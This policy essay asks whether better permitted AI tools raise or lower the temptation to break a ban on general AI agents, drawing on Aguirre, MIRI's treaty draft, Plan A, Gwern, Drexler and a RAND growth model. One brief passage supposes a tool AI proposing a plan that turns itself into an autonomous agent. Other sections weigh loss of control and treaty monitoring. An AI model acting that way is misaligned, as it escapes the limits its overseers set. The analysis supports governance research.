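# The temptation to break a ban on general AI as permitted AI tools improve

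## What a ban on general AI would allow, and what breaking it would gain

A proposed ban on general AI, in national law or a treaty, would prohibit building artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work without supervision, and would leave other AI legal. People who propose a ban usually worry that nobody could control such systems, or that whoever did control them would have too much power. They rarely oppose AI as such. They expect legal AI to keep helping doctors, programmers and scientists, and many want it to improve.

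A ban on general AI has to hold for years while the permitted tools improve, and each improvement might change what a government or company would gain by breaking the ban. Better tools might leave little worth cheating for, but they might also make cheating quicker.

A ban on general AI would permit tool AI, which informs people, designs things for them or does bounded tasks, while people direct it and act on the results. The ban would forbid general agents, which are highly capable, broad in scope and able to pursue goals without step-by-step human direction.

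Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, offers one clear way to draw the line. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) locates the danger where three properties meet: high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system with only one or two of them falls on the safe side of the line, however good it is at what it does. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superb at that task and does nothing else. A Go program chooses its own moves and beats every human player, so it has intelligence and a kind of autonomy within the game, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as booking a flight. The chatbots of early 2025 had the breadth and a fair amount of the competence, but they lacked independence, since they gave answers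 and the user decided what to do with them. In Aguirre's view, people are so effective because they combine all three properties, and a program that also combined them could let an employer replace a person outright.

He treats these properties as matters of degree, and autonomy may be the easiest to add. It lagged when he wrote, but he gave 90% odds that known add-on techniques, rather than sheer scale or new discoveries, would bring AI agency up to human level. Software wrapped around a language model can already turn it into an agent of sorts. So the step from a legal system to an illegal one may be shorter than the definitions suggest. His definition of tool AI is also broader than the name implies, including narrow systems, general-purpose models of roughly human ability, and even small agents, provided people can guarantee their control over them.

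### Four proposals

Aguirre's proposal works mostly through compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI, which engineers often count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Governments would tally and cap the compute used to train a model and to run it, and security features inside the chips would help enforce the caps. Developers whose systems combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they pay for harm even if they were not careless. Those who build more limited systems would get a safe harbour, which ought to push investment towards tools. Safety requirements would rise with the risk. The ban has no end date. According to the essay's website, Keep the Future Human, systems with the dangerous combination are off limits "until we can guarantee they are secure".

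The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, is closer to a petition than a plan. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, have signed its call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Read literally, the Statement would allow an autonomous general system that only matched the best human experts, while Aguirre's test would rule out such a system.

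Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote the Statement and try to turn its prohibition into a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Nobody could gather more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. Existing AI would stay in use, but the draft leaves tools little room to improve. Two models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four to five times as much training compute as the limit, and the draft also restricts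 research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, and they think the halt might have to last for decades.

Plan A is the newest of the four, and it would let AI go furthest. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit of the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and Axios' *First look* (2026) carried the launch on 9 July 2026. The announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of such agreements, gives the schedule: the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause each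 side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training happens only in audited clusters. (Semafor wrote of a pause of "a couple of years", but Gan's dates make it five.)

These proposals differ greatly in their ceiling, the highest AI capability that a ban allows. The MIRI draft sets the ceiling for new training below some models of 2025. Plan A sets it at about the level where Aguirre's "full" artificial general intelligence begins, so some of the systems it freezes in place but leaves running might be general agents by his test. The best permitted tools, which a cheater would compare with what it could gain by breaking the ban, would therefore be much stronger under Plan A than under the MIRI draft.

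### Where they stand in November 2026

None of the four is law. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and it does not seem to exist now. In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

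The nearest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to in September 2026, along with a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" (SI) is Trump's name for AI of every kind, so the White House's title does not mean that the two countries are discussing the sort of ban that the Statement asks for.

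The results in November were modest. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue came without a commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Press reports of the summit also do not seem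 to mention a separate session of the dialogue.

This is one official's spoken account of an understanding about how armies use AI. It covers only one of Aguirre's properties, autonomy, and only in military use. Neither country would breach the understanding by building a general agent.

### Secret breach and open exit

Breaking out means building or running a general agent in breach of the ban. A party can do this in secret or after announcing that it is leaving.

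A party that secretly breaks the ban still benefits from it during the project, because its rivals continue to comply and trade continues. But it has to work with hidden chips and few people. The central aim of the MIRI draft is to assure each party that the others have no such projects. A party that leaves openly can use all its chips and scientists, but everyone else knows from the first day. The consequences depend on the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two versions in the literature. In the ordinary one, a violation leads to sanctions or goes to the United Nations Security Council. In the other, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Leaving openly looks close to useless under the second version unless the party also has machines that no key controls. A country could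 also combine the methods by preparing in secret and declaring its exit only when it was nearly done.

Breakout time is how long a capable actor needs to get from what the ban permits to a working general agent. The response window is the part of that time left to other parties after they detect a breach and before it becomes decisive. They have nearly the whole breakout time if the actor leaves the ban openly, and less if it breaches the ban in secret. Gan also subtracts the delay in carrying out a response, sensibly, since a government that finds a hidden data centre still has to decide what to do about it. According to Gan, the window shrinks as chips accumulate during a pause.

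### A company's reasons and a state's

Aguirre argues that companies want general agents because such agents could replace workers one for one, while tools only make workers more productive. Labour costs are a large part of the roughly $100 trillion annual world economy, and firms that would not pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool would pay that much to replace an employee. If he is right, a company's gain from breaking a ban would come mostly from wages.

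In Aguirre's account, states are motivated by fear. Their military and intelligence leaders think general AI could be as revolutionary as nuclear weapons, and they do not want a rival to have it first. Trump has said something similar in public. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) quotes his remark from 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins". Aguirre thinks both motives rest on a mistake, because the winner would not control what it had built.

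Companies and states also face different punishments. A company that breaks the ban on its own faces courts, inspectors and liability at home. A state has no authority above it and worries about what other states will do. The hard case is a state that quietly wants its own company to succeed, because it can choose not to enforce the ban, leaving the company with little to fear from the law.

### The net gain

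The value gap, G, is the extra economic or military value that a general agent would yield over the best permitted tools at the same date. Let q be the chance that the actor finishes before others respond, and P its loss if they respond first. Let r be the chance that, once it has finished, it loses control of the system, and L its loss in that case. The net gain from breaking out is

q[(1 − r)G − rL] − (1 − q)P

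The term in brackets is the average value of finishing, which is the gap if the builders keep control minus the damage if they do not. The actor gets this with probability q. Otherwise, others stop the actor or catch up, and the actor loses P.

Better tools raise the baseline against which G is measured, which lowers G. They might also make an agent more valuable, since an agent can use the same tools, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. G also depends on the legal economy. In a LessWrong discussion of Kokotajlo's plan, one commenter argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would confer little strategic advantage under Plan A, where AI is plentiful. In a world that had dismantled its chip supply chain, the same project might confer a real advantage.

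Tools can also raise or lower q. Systems that write code or help with AI research bring a would-be cheater closer to a general agent before it breaks any rule. Systems that sift supply chain records and power consumption data would help the other side notice cheating sooner.

P covers sanctions, attacks on the project and the loss of any benefits the ban's members share. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might get access to AI infrastructure for allowed uses in return for joining, and losing that access would hurt more as the tools improved. But P can also be small. In Gan's model, the other parties respond to a breach by restarting development, so a cheater caught in time faces a race, which it may not mind very much.

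Tools could lower r by speeding up safety research, though a secret project that is short of time and outside reviewers may not benefit much. Tools barely change L, because human extinction is equally bad whatever the legal AI can do. L does depend on whose losses are counted, so an actor that ignores harm to others will set it too low.

If r exceeds G/(G + L), then rL exceeds (1 − r)G, the bracket is negative, and breaking out is not worthwhile even for an actor that is certain to finish first. A smaller value gap G lowers that threshold, so a smaller risk of losing control should be enough to deter an actor that already has good tools. When the bracket is positive, call its value V. Breaking out is then worthwhile only if q is above P/(P + V). Tools that shrink G also shrink V, which raises the chance of success a cheater needs. If the same tools have raised its actual chance by more than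 that, the temptation has grown even though V is smaller.

All of these are the actor's own estimates, and a leader who believes that winning is everything will use a large G and perhaps a small r. The formula also sets the value of staying inside the ban at zero, which is right only for an actor that trusts the others to stay inside too. In Gan's game, both countries would gain from cooperating, but a race between them is still a stable outcome. A government that suspects its rival is already cheating compares breaking the ban with coming second, so it may break the ban even when the formula gives a negative net gain.

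## The view that the gain from breaking out grows

Some writers expect the gap in value between general agents and permitted tools to widen as the tools improve. A tool's user has to read its output, decide what to do and do it, and this takes about as long with an excellent tool as with a mediocre one. A general agent would not need the user, so it would add more once the tools are good and the user causes most of the delay. If these writers are right, a ban becomes harder to keep as the AI it permits gets better.

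### The person as the slowest step

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work the way Google Maps does. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In his description, tools and agents both calculate which action would be best, but a tool only displays the answer, while an agent carries it out. He thought a powerful AI that only displayed its answers would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent.

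*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2018), an influential reply by the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern, argues that people want directions only so they can arrive, preferably without driving, so they will choose a self-driving car over Google Maps unless the car is considerably worse. Likewise, a trader has little use for excellent advice about a stock that is worth buying for only a few microseconds.

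High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, illustrates the argument. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast. If the program and the person each take one second (an unrealistic assumption), removing the person doubles the speed. Once the software is ten times as fast, a decision takes 1.1 seconds with the person and 0.1 seconds without, so removing the person makes the system eleven times as fast.

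But the time saved is one second in both cases, and whether the value gap has grown depends on what extra speed is worth. In trading, the fastest firm takes most of the profit, so an elevenfold advantage is worth far more than a twofold one. A hospital that reads a fixed number of scans a day would save the same amount of doctors' time in both cases. The gap grows only where people could use much more of the work or where they need to be faster than a rival.

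Gwern expects people to cause errors as well as delays, as he thinks they did in chess. Users of a good tool lose the skill to check it, and then their corrections do more harm than good. He accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the switch to agents, but he expects the pressure to switch to persist.

Most of these examples involve narrow agents. A trading program and a self-driving car act on their own but lack generality, so Aguirre's test would allow both. The same is true of YouTube's recommendation system. An early version predicted which video a viewer would watch next. Its replacement used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions, and considered where each recommendation would lead the viewer later. A lead researcher on the project said in 2019 that it was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The examples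 show that autonomy is valuable, but companies could keep much of that value under a ban on general agents.

A ban would forgo autonomy across many kinds of work. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that special-purpose software could never cover every task in a modern economy. Writing it all would take so long that some tasks would change and new ones would appear before the programs were ready. A general agent could learn new tasks as they arose. This is a better argument for a lasting value gap than the trading example, but it gives no reason to think that the gap grows. Each new narrow program covers a little more of the economy, so a general agent has less to add.

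### Choosing what to learn from

Second, Gwern thinks agents will also beat tools at thinking, even at plain prediction. Learning well requires many choices, and software that has learned to choose can make those choices better than a fixed procedure can.

Some of the choices happen inside a single calculation. A neural network with an "attention" mechanism selects which parts of its input to focus on, which improved machine translation and image recognition. Other networks adjust how long they work on a problem. During training, a program can pick the examples it learns from. If a network has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, it may label everything a dog, and another cat photograph would help it much more than another dog photograph. Programs can also search for better designs for new networks.

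Choosing which examples to test can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a program has to find a cut-off point on a scale by checking which side of it various examples fall on. To locate the point to within a thousandth of the scale, it needs something like a thousand randomly chosen examples, but only about ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range.

Acting in the world, or in a game, also produces data that nobody has collected. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, its Go program, to predict the moves of human players. Playing against itself then took the program from professional to superhuman strength, because it explored positions that never came up in the human games. Similarly, a large set of random robot arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system could not learn to grip by studying that set alone. It could learn by trying a movement, seeing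 what happens and adjusting.

The evidence is good, but it concerns a narrower kind of tool than the proposed bans would permit. Gwern's tool AI learns only by prediction and never acts. Aguirre would permit attention mechanisms, automatic selection of training data and self-play at Go, since none of them makes a system general. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is stricter, because it restricts research into training methods. The second claim therefore shows that outlawing every sort of machine choice would give up a lot of capability. It is weaker evidence about the gap between the best legal systems and a general agent.

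A general agent would probably still have some advantage over permitted tools. It could run its own experiments in the outside world, change which field it investigates, and gather evidence that no person had thought to request. None of the results in Gwern's essay measure the value of these abilities. Gwern says that systems that make these choices are harder to build and take more computing to train, but perform better, and that the gap "probably grows" as chips and datasets get bigger and tasks get harder. The claim that the gap grows is a reasonable guess.

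### The superset proof

The essay also gives a short proof, which Gwern calls trivial, that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can limit itself to communicating, as a tool does, so it can always match the tool's performance, and it may do better where acting would help.

He attaches two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and a long enough future to benefit from its experiments. These conditions are demanding in the settings that worry governments. An agent learns when to hold back partly by acting when it shouldn't have, which is harmless in an Atari game but can do serious damage on a power grid.

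Even when both conditions hold, the proof establishes very little about breaking a ban. It shows only that the best agents match or exceed the best tools, so the gap could be zero, and Gwern admits that someone could accept the argument and still think the two equally intelligent. The proof also compares systems that had the same resources. A government that breaks a ban in secret would be comparing an agent trained on hidden chips by a small team with legal tools that thousands of people had built openly on far more compute. The agent's extra options would not make it better if its builders lacked the resources to train it properly. Finally, the proof does not show how the gap changes over time. If next year's tools are better, next year's best agent will be at least as good as they are, but the gap could grow, stay constant or shrink.

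### An agent that inherits good tools

A different argument links better tools to a more valuable agent. People who worried about AI before language models often imagined that the first agents would understand the world poorly and plan badly. These agents would have some influence, as an ordinary person does, and others would have time to notice problems. That picture is less plausible if good planning and forecasting tools already exist when the first competent agent arrives, because the agent could use them immediately.

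This would be a planning overhang, by analogy with the hardware overhang, the stock of chips that builds up during a pause and developers can use all at once when it ends. The permitted tools would speed up whatever came next, even though they would not be dangerous themselves.

On this view, the gain from breaking out can grow even though people can use the same tools. Suppose a planning tool goes from somewhat worse than a competent person to about as good. People gain little, since they could already plan at that level, but an agent with no other source of planning skill gains a great deal. The improvement therefore raises the value of the agent by more than the value of the legal economy, and G goes up.

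The argument is weaker once the tools have overtaken people, because each further improvement then gives people something new too, and the agent no longer gains more from it than they do. Under Plan A, the scenario that freezes AI at the level of top human experts, most of the improvements that favor the agent would already have happened. The argument also assumes that the agent lacks planning skill. If a state builds its agent by wrapping software around a permitted general-purpose model, which looks like the easiest way, the model already has that skill. A better tool then mainly makes the agent easier to build, which affects the chance of success (q) as well as the size of the gain.

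*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on LessWrong, imagines someone asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be smarter than anyone on the staff. For almost any goal, then, a very good plan would be to run the tool as an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI, the better the plan. Commenters objected that real requests are limited, and that a system told to do a finite thing and stop would have no reason to build something that keeps going. The author replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest a plan that turns it into an agent.

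A government that asked its permitted AI systems how to win a trade war or catch up with a rival might get back a competent plan for breaking the ban. It would not need to think of the idea itself, though people would still have to accept the plan.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Matthew Barnett made the boldest claim about the size of the gain. He is a critic of long pauses who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he warned that any nation that broke a global pause by developing advanced AI could become incredibly rich, "perhaps even richer than the entire rest of the world combined within a decade". By advanced AI he meant systems that could do nearly all intellectual work for under $25 per hour of the AI's thinking time.

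Barnett says many economic models imply that AI which can substitute for human workers would greatly enlarge the effective labour force, and that output would grow with it. He then compares a pause to the effort to stop tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would all be better off with a high minimum tax on capital, but any single country can attract capital by undercutting the others, and tax havens have survived every attempt to abolish them. He argues that the reward for developing advanced AI would be much larger than for being a tax haven. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he says he is unsure of this.

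The essay does not consider a world with excellent legal tools, so it measures the gain against something like the economy of 2023. It also gives no calculation for its ten-year claim. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. To match all other countries combined within ten years, it would have to triple in size relative to them, by growing about 12% a year faster. A country with 3% of world output would have to grow about 42% a year faster, so the essay's claim about "any nation" is very strong.

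Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the economics more carefully and calls its conclusions tentative. If AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can invest its output in more AI labour, which produces more output to invest. Growth would then speed up, and an initial lead would widen. Trade weakens the effect, because the other countries can form a bloc that is larger than the leader. A leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, and the essay suggests the United States might get there through a lead in AI. According to the essay, a harder objection to answer is that countries that are behind can copy what the leader invents, as poorer countries did throughout the twentieth century. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from selling their best products abroad, which would make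 the country poorer in the short run.

Copying matters even more to a country that breaks a ban, because its rivals have held back by choice. They have the chips and the scientists, and they could start building general AI themselves as soon as they saw one economy pulling ahead. Barnett's claim holds only if they wait for most of a decade.

A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes the strongest case against this objection. The commenter argues that once AIs do nearly all of a country's AI research, few people know the secrets and foreign governments have nobody to recruit as a spy. Even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years or perhaps months, so long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Avoiding an embargo seems the hardest of these conditions to meet after breaking a treaty.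 Another RAND study describes the same disagreement more generally. One side expects rivals to erode an early lead in general AI by imitating it, and is unsure only how quickly, while the other thinks a leader might entrench itself permanently.

Barnett has since restated the view with his co-founders in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that full automation is inevitable because agents will have "immense utility that mere AI tools cannot" provide. In their example, someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They say any nation that declined to adopt AI would quickly fall far behind.

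Mechanize's founders have a commercial stake in this argument. The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025) reports that the three believe they can eventually automate most white-collar jobs, and their essay ends with a recruitment notice. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) rejects their determinism and argues that societies can choose which technologies to advance first. But the Mechanize essay offers a useful test for whether a ban will last, which is how well the alternatives do the same job. Barnett and colleagues argue that the United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal, oil and gas did the same job almost as cheaply, while nuclear weapons spread despite efforts to limit them because nothing else came close. They class general agents with the weapons. By their own test, though, tools that keep improving would make general agents more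 like the power stations, because the legal substitutes would come closer to matching them.

### RAND's two worlds

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on the gap is *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) by Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American policy research organisation RAND. He compares two economies that are identical in 2025 and follows them to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems work on their own, do any job at least as well as a person, and can multiply. He describes these as extremes, not predictions.

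Both economies make goods and services from physical capital (K), labour and technology (A). The difference lies in what counts as labour:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × [A × H]^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ωN)]^0.65

Y is output, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers that one agent is worth, between 1 and 10. The plus sign in the second equation makes agents perfect substitutes for people. Tools do not appear in the first equation, so they raise output only by speeding up research, which raises A.

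The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware there is and how many agents each unit of it can support. Each year the economy invests between 0.3% and 10% of its output in computing hardware, and the price of that hardware falls by 15% a year. Depending on the setting, an agent needs between 100 and 100,000 petaFLOP-days. The lower figure is a little more than a machine with the estimated computing power of a human brain would use in a working year. From some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also raises the number of agents that each unit can support, which represents agents helping to make more agents.

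In both worlds, technology (A) grows faster with more researchers, but new ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate falls roughly with the square root of accumulated knowledge. In Tool World, AI multiplies each human researcher's output by 1.1 to 1.9. In Agent World, agents join the research workforce, and each counts as 1 to 20 human researchers.

Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI settings, and Sytsma labels several of them "pure speculation". He therefore ran the model 1,000 times, each time with a different random combination. His table of results gives these averages for 2025 to 2045:

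| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | Mean GDP in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 | – |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 | 3.55 |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median run. Sytsma in places describes Agent World's final economy as "three" or "nearly four" times larger, but the table supports a ratio of 3.55, which he rounds to 3.6.

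That average is much higher than the result of a typical run. An advantage of 2.6 points a year, compounded for twenty years, makes an economy about 1.65 times as large. The mean is more than twice that because in some runs Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude bigger. In a set of 1,000 runs, a single run with a ratio of 1,000 adds 1 to the mean. A government planning on the middle of the distribution would expect to be about two-thirds richer by 2045, with a small chance of an unprecedented gain.

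The economies start level, and in most runs Agent World begins to pull away only after 10 to 15 years, between 2035 and 2040. This helps explain Sytsma's estimate of how large Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be to make up for the output lost by 2045. At a discount rate of 8% a year, they would have to equal between 1.2 and 2.8 times a single year's output, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. The range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times if the difference in growth continues after 2045.

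A country that keeps to a ban for another year also gives up the kind of gain that comes from an earlier takeoff. In the median run, bringing the agents' takeoff forward by one year was worth about 60% of a year's output, with a range from 20% to 380%. This estimate counts all growth after the takeoff, including growth that would have happened without agents. Ordinary growth of 2% a year gives about 20% by the same method, so the agents' own contribution in the median run is probably nearer 40%.

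In runs where agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. In runs where they make up 90% or more, its advantage by 2045 is much larger, though Sytsma variously puts it at over 15 points a year, at least 25 and over 30. He attributes the jump to research, where new ideas get harder to find until there are enough agents to overcome the difficulty. Technology growth in these runs dips below its starting rate around 2040, then rises to 1.4 times that rate in 2045.

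Research may not be the main cause. The starting rate was 0.9% a year, and 1.4 times that is about 1.3%, which would account for less than one point of growth in 2045. Most of a 30-point advantage would have to come from the number of agents at work and the capital they produce. The agents' share of research is also an outcome of each run, not something anyone in the model chooses. Cheap, plentiful agents raise both the share and growth, so the two would rise together even if research contributed little.

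Tool World won in 2% of the runs, by only about 0.1 points a year on average. These runs had few, inefficient agents. The result is odd, because an economy with both agents and tools should do at least as well as one with tools alone, as in Gwern's superset proof. The cause may be that Sytsma's formula for research in Agent World leaves out the boost that tools give to human researchers, although he writes that researchers in both worlds use AI tools. With hardly any agents, research in Agent World then gets little help from either agents or tools.

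### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma acknowledges that his main result is unsurprising, because he defines Tool World as an economy held back by human population growth and then removes that limit in Agent World. He also assumes weak tools. An AI that helped every accountant and programmer do twice as much work would add nothing to output in the model unless it also helped researchers. The boost to researchers is a fixed multiple within each run, so the tools of 2045 are no better than those of 2025. Under these rules, Tool World probably could not have grown much faster than 2% a year.

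Agent World, by contrast, benefits from falling hardware prices. By 2045 computing hardware costs about 4% of what it did in 2025, so a dollar buys 26 times as much. At the strongest setting for agents making agents, each unit of hardware also supports 26 times as many agents, so a dollar of new hardware supports nearly 700 times as many as in 2025. In the model, agents and people are perfect substitutes, so no job that only people can do slows the economy. Sytsma concedes that growth would be much lower if agents and people had to work together, as studies of current AI suggest they do.

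So the direction of the result comes from the definitions, and only its size depends on the simulations. The size depended mostly on how many agents a unit of hardware supports and how much of its output the economy invests in hardware. The quality of the permitted tools made much less difference. Better research tools narrow the gap in the model, since they speed up Tool World and leave Agent World unchanged. The gap widens over the years because compute gets cheaper and agents accumulate. The model is therefore not evidence that better tools make cheating more attractive, even though both happen over the same years.

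In the model, an economy makes large gains only if it invests heavily in compute and has agents throughout its workforce. A secret project would probably be too small for that. A state that left the ban openly could invest enough, but the model leaves out how other countries would respond. If they did nothing, a United States with the average advantage of 3.8 points a year would need about thirty years to match the rest of the world's combined output, three times as long as Barnett suggested. In some of the extreme runs, it would take much less time.

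Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want, that displaced workers cause no crisis, and that no war interrupts the growth. He therefore calls the result an upper bound on the economic benefits. In the formula for the net gain, he has estimated G for a whole economy with r, the chance of losing control, set to zero.

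## The view that good tools shrink the gain

Sytsma's Tool World grows slowly partly because his tools only speed up research. Other writers expect permitted AI to do much more. They think a general agent is valuable only for the work it does, and that a large enough collection of specialised systems could do the same work. Each system added would leave a general agent with less to contribute, so a ban would become easier to keep as the permitted tools improved.

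### Many services in place of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives the fullest version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He pictures advanced AI as a set of services that each do one kind of task, such as translating text or driving a car. One of the services develops new ones. When people want something that no existing service can do, this one builds a service that can, so the set keeps growing towards an end point where it covers every task a general agent could do. Drexler calls that end point comprehensive AI services.

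Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, explains the idea by comparing AI programs with physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body. Engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than the body can. By the same reasoning, nobody needs a single program that both translates and plays Go.

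Drexler argues that general agents offer "no compelling value" because buyers want results and have little reason to mind whether one system or fifty produced them. A hospital wants care for its patients, and an army wants to disarm its opponent. No single job needs every skill, and a development service can add skills for new jobs by building new systems, as a general agent would by learning. Separate systems also let engineers test each part, reuse the parts that work and have one system look for faults in another's proposals. In an agent that keeps modifying itself, all of this is hidden inside one program.

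Bostrom's point that special-purpose software could never cover a modern economy depends on how long each program takes to write. If AI writes the programs, the software might keep up. Suppose AI services cover 60 of every 100 kinds of task that a general agent could do. The agent then adds 40, and once the services cover 95, it adds only 5. The value it adds also shrinks, unless the last five are worth more than all the others, which could happen if the rest of the work depends on them.

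Drexler uses engineering design as an example. A conversational program turns a customer's words and sketches into a rough description, and another program turns the description into a technical specification. Design programs then propose candidates, simulate them, score them against the specification and save useful results in a library for later projects. Designs that pass go into use, and the developers learn from how they perform.

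The customer takes part throughout. Gwern would count this as a delay, but Drexler counts it as part of the job, because a design system has to find out what the customer wants. His argument is convincing for design, where a few choices by the customer direct a great deal of machine work. High-frequency trading is different because the firm always wants the same thing, and Drexler accepts that speed favours machine decisions in such cases.

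### Automated research without an agent

People who fear an "intelligence explosion" have usually imagined an agent that improves itself, gets better at doing so, and soon far surpasses everyone else. If very fast AI progress required such an agent, a government that banned general agents would give up a great deal.

Drexler thinks fast progress does not require such an agent. AI research consists of separate tasks, such as devising components, choosing a design, training it and testing the result, and specialised tools can take over these tasks one at a time. Advances in AI then include better tools for AI research, so progress can speed up without any system modifying itself. People would do less of the technical work and spend more time describing what they want and judging what they get. They would not have to approve every step, because basic research produces algorithms and components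 that do nothing until someone applies them.

He also argues that a program would need to be very good at building AI before it could improve itself into a general agent. Its developers would notice this skill and could use it to build ordinary services first. By then they would have a comparable alternative to a self-improving agent, so they would have no reason to build the skill into one.

If he is right about the order of events, a state that can build a general agent already has excellent tools, so the agent would add little value beyond them. But he describes a world where developers can use automated research freely. Under a ban that restricts AI research, a hidden laboratory might be able to build a general agent while the legal economy still runs on much weaker tools.

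Drexler goes further and says that "comprehensive" in his model means the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence, so anyone who names a service that only a general agent could provide has misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible. This reverses Gwern's superset proof, because a comprehensive set of services can do whatever an agent can, partly because some of the services are themselves agents. Like Gwern's proof, the argument is true almost by definition. It does not show how large the gap is when the services are good but far from comprehensive, which is when a government would be deciding whether to break a ban.

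### Drexler's second thoughts in 2023

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after language models came into wide use. He thought his general picture had held up, since companies were selling AI as services and using models to help train other models. But he had expected separate systems for separate jobs, and a single language model could do many jobs with light adaptation. In 2019 he had argued that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He now wrote that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut this argument, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

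He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable, or safer, than an equally capable set of task-focused systems, but he expected people to build such agents. He listed intellectual inertia, institutional inertia, convenient anthropomorphism and bragging rights as bad reasons for doing so. In 2019 he had similarly written that general agents would probably arrive "unless actively prevented" because so many people dreamed of building them.

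Drexler, the best-known advocate of the view that tools can match agents, doesn't expect a ban to hold on its own. He writes in the abstract of his 2019 report that self-modifying agents lose their practical value even as they become easier to build. In the formula for the net gain, G falls while q rises. If G fell to zero, an actor interested only in economic or military value would have nothing to gain at any q. But a laboratory director who wants to be first, or a president who believes that the winner takes everything, would expect the same reward from an easier project.

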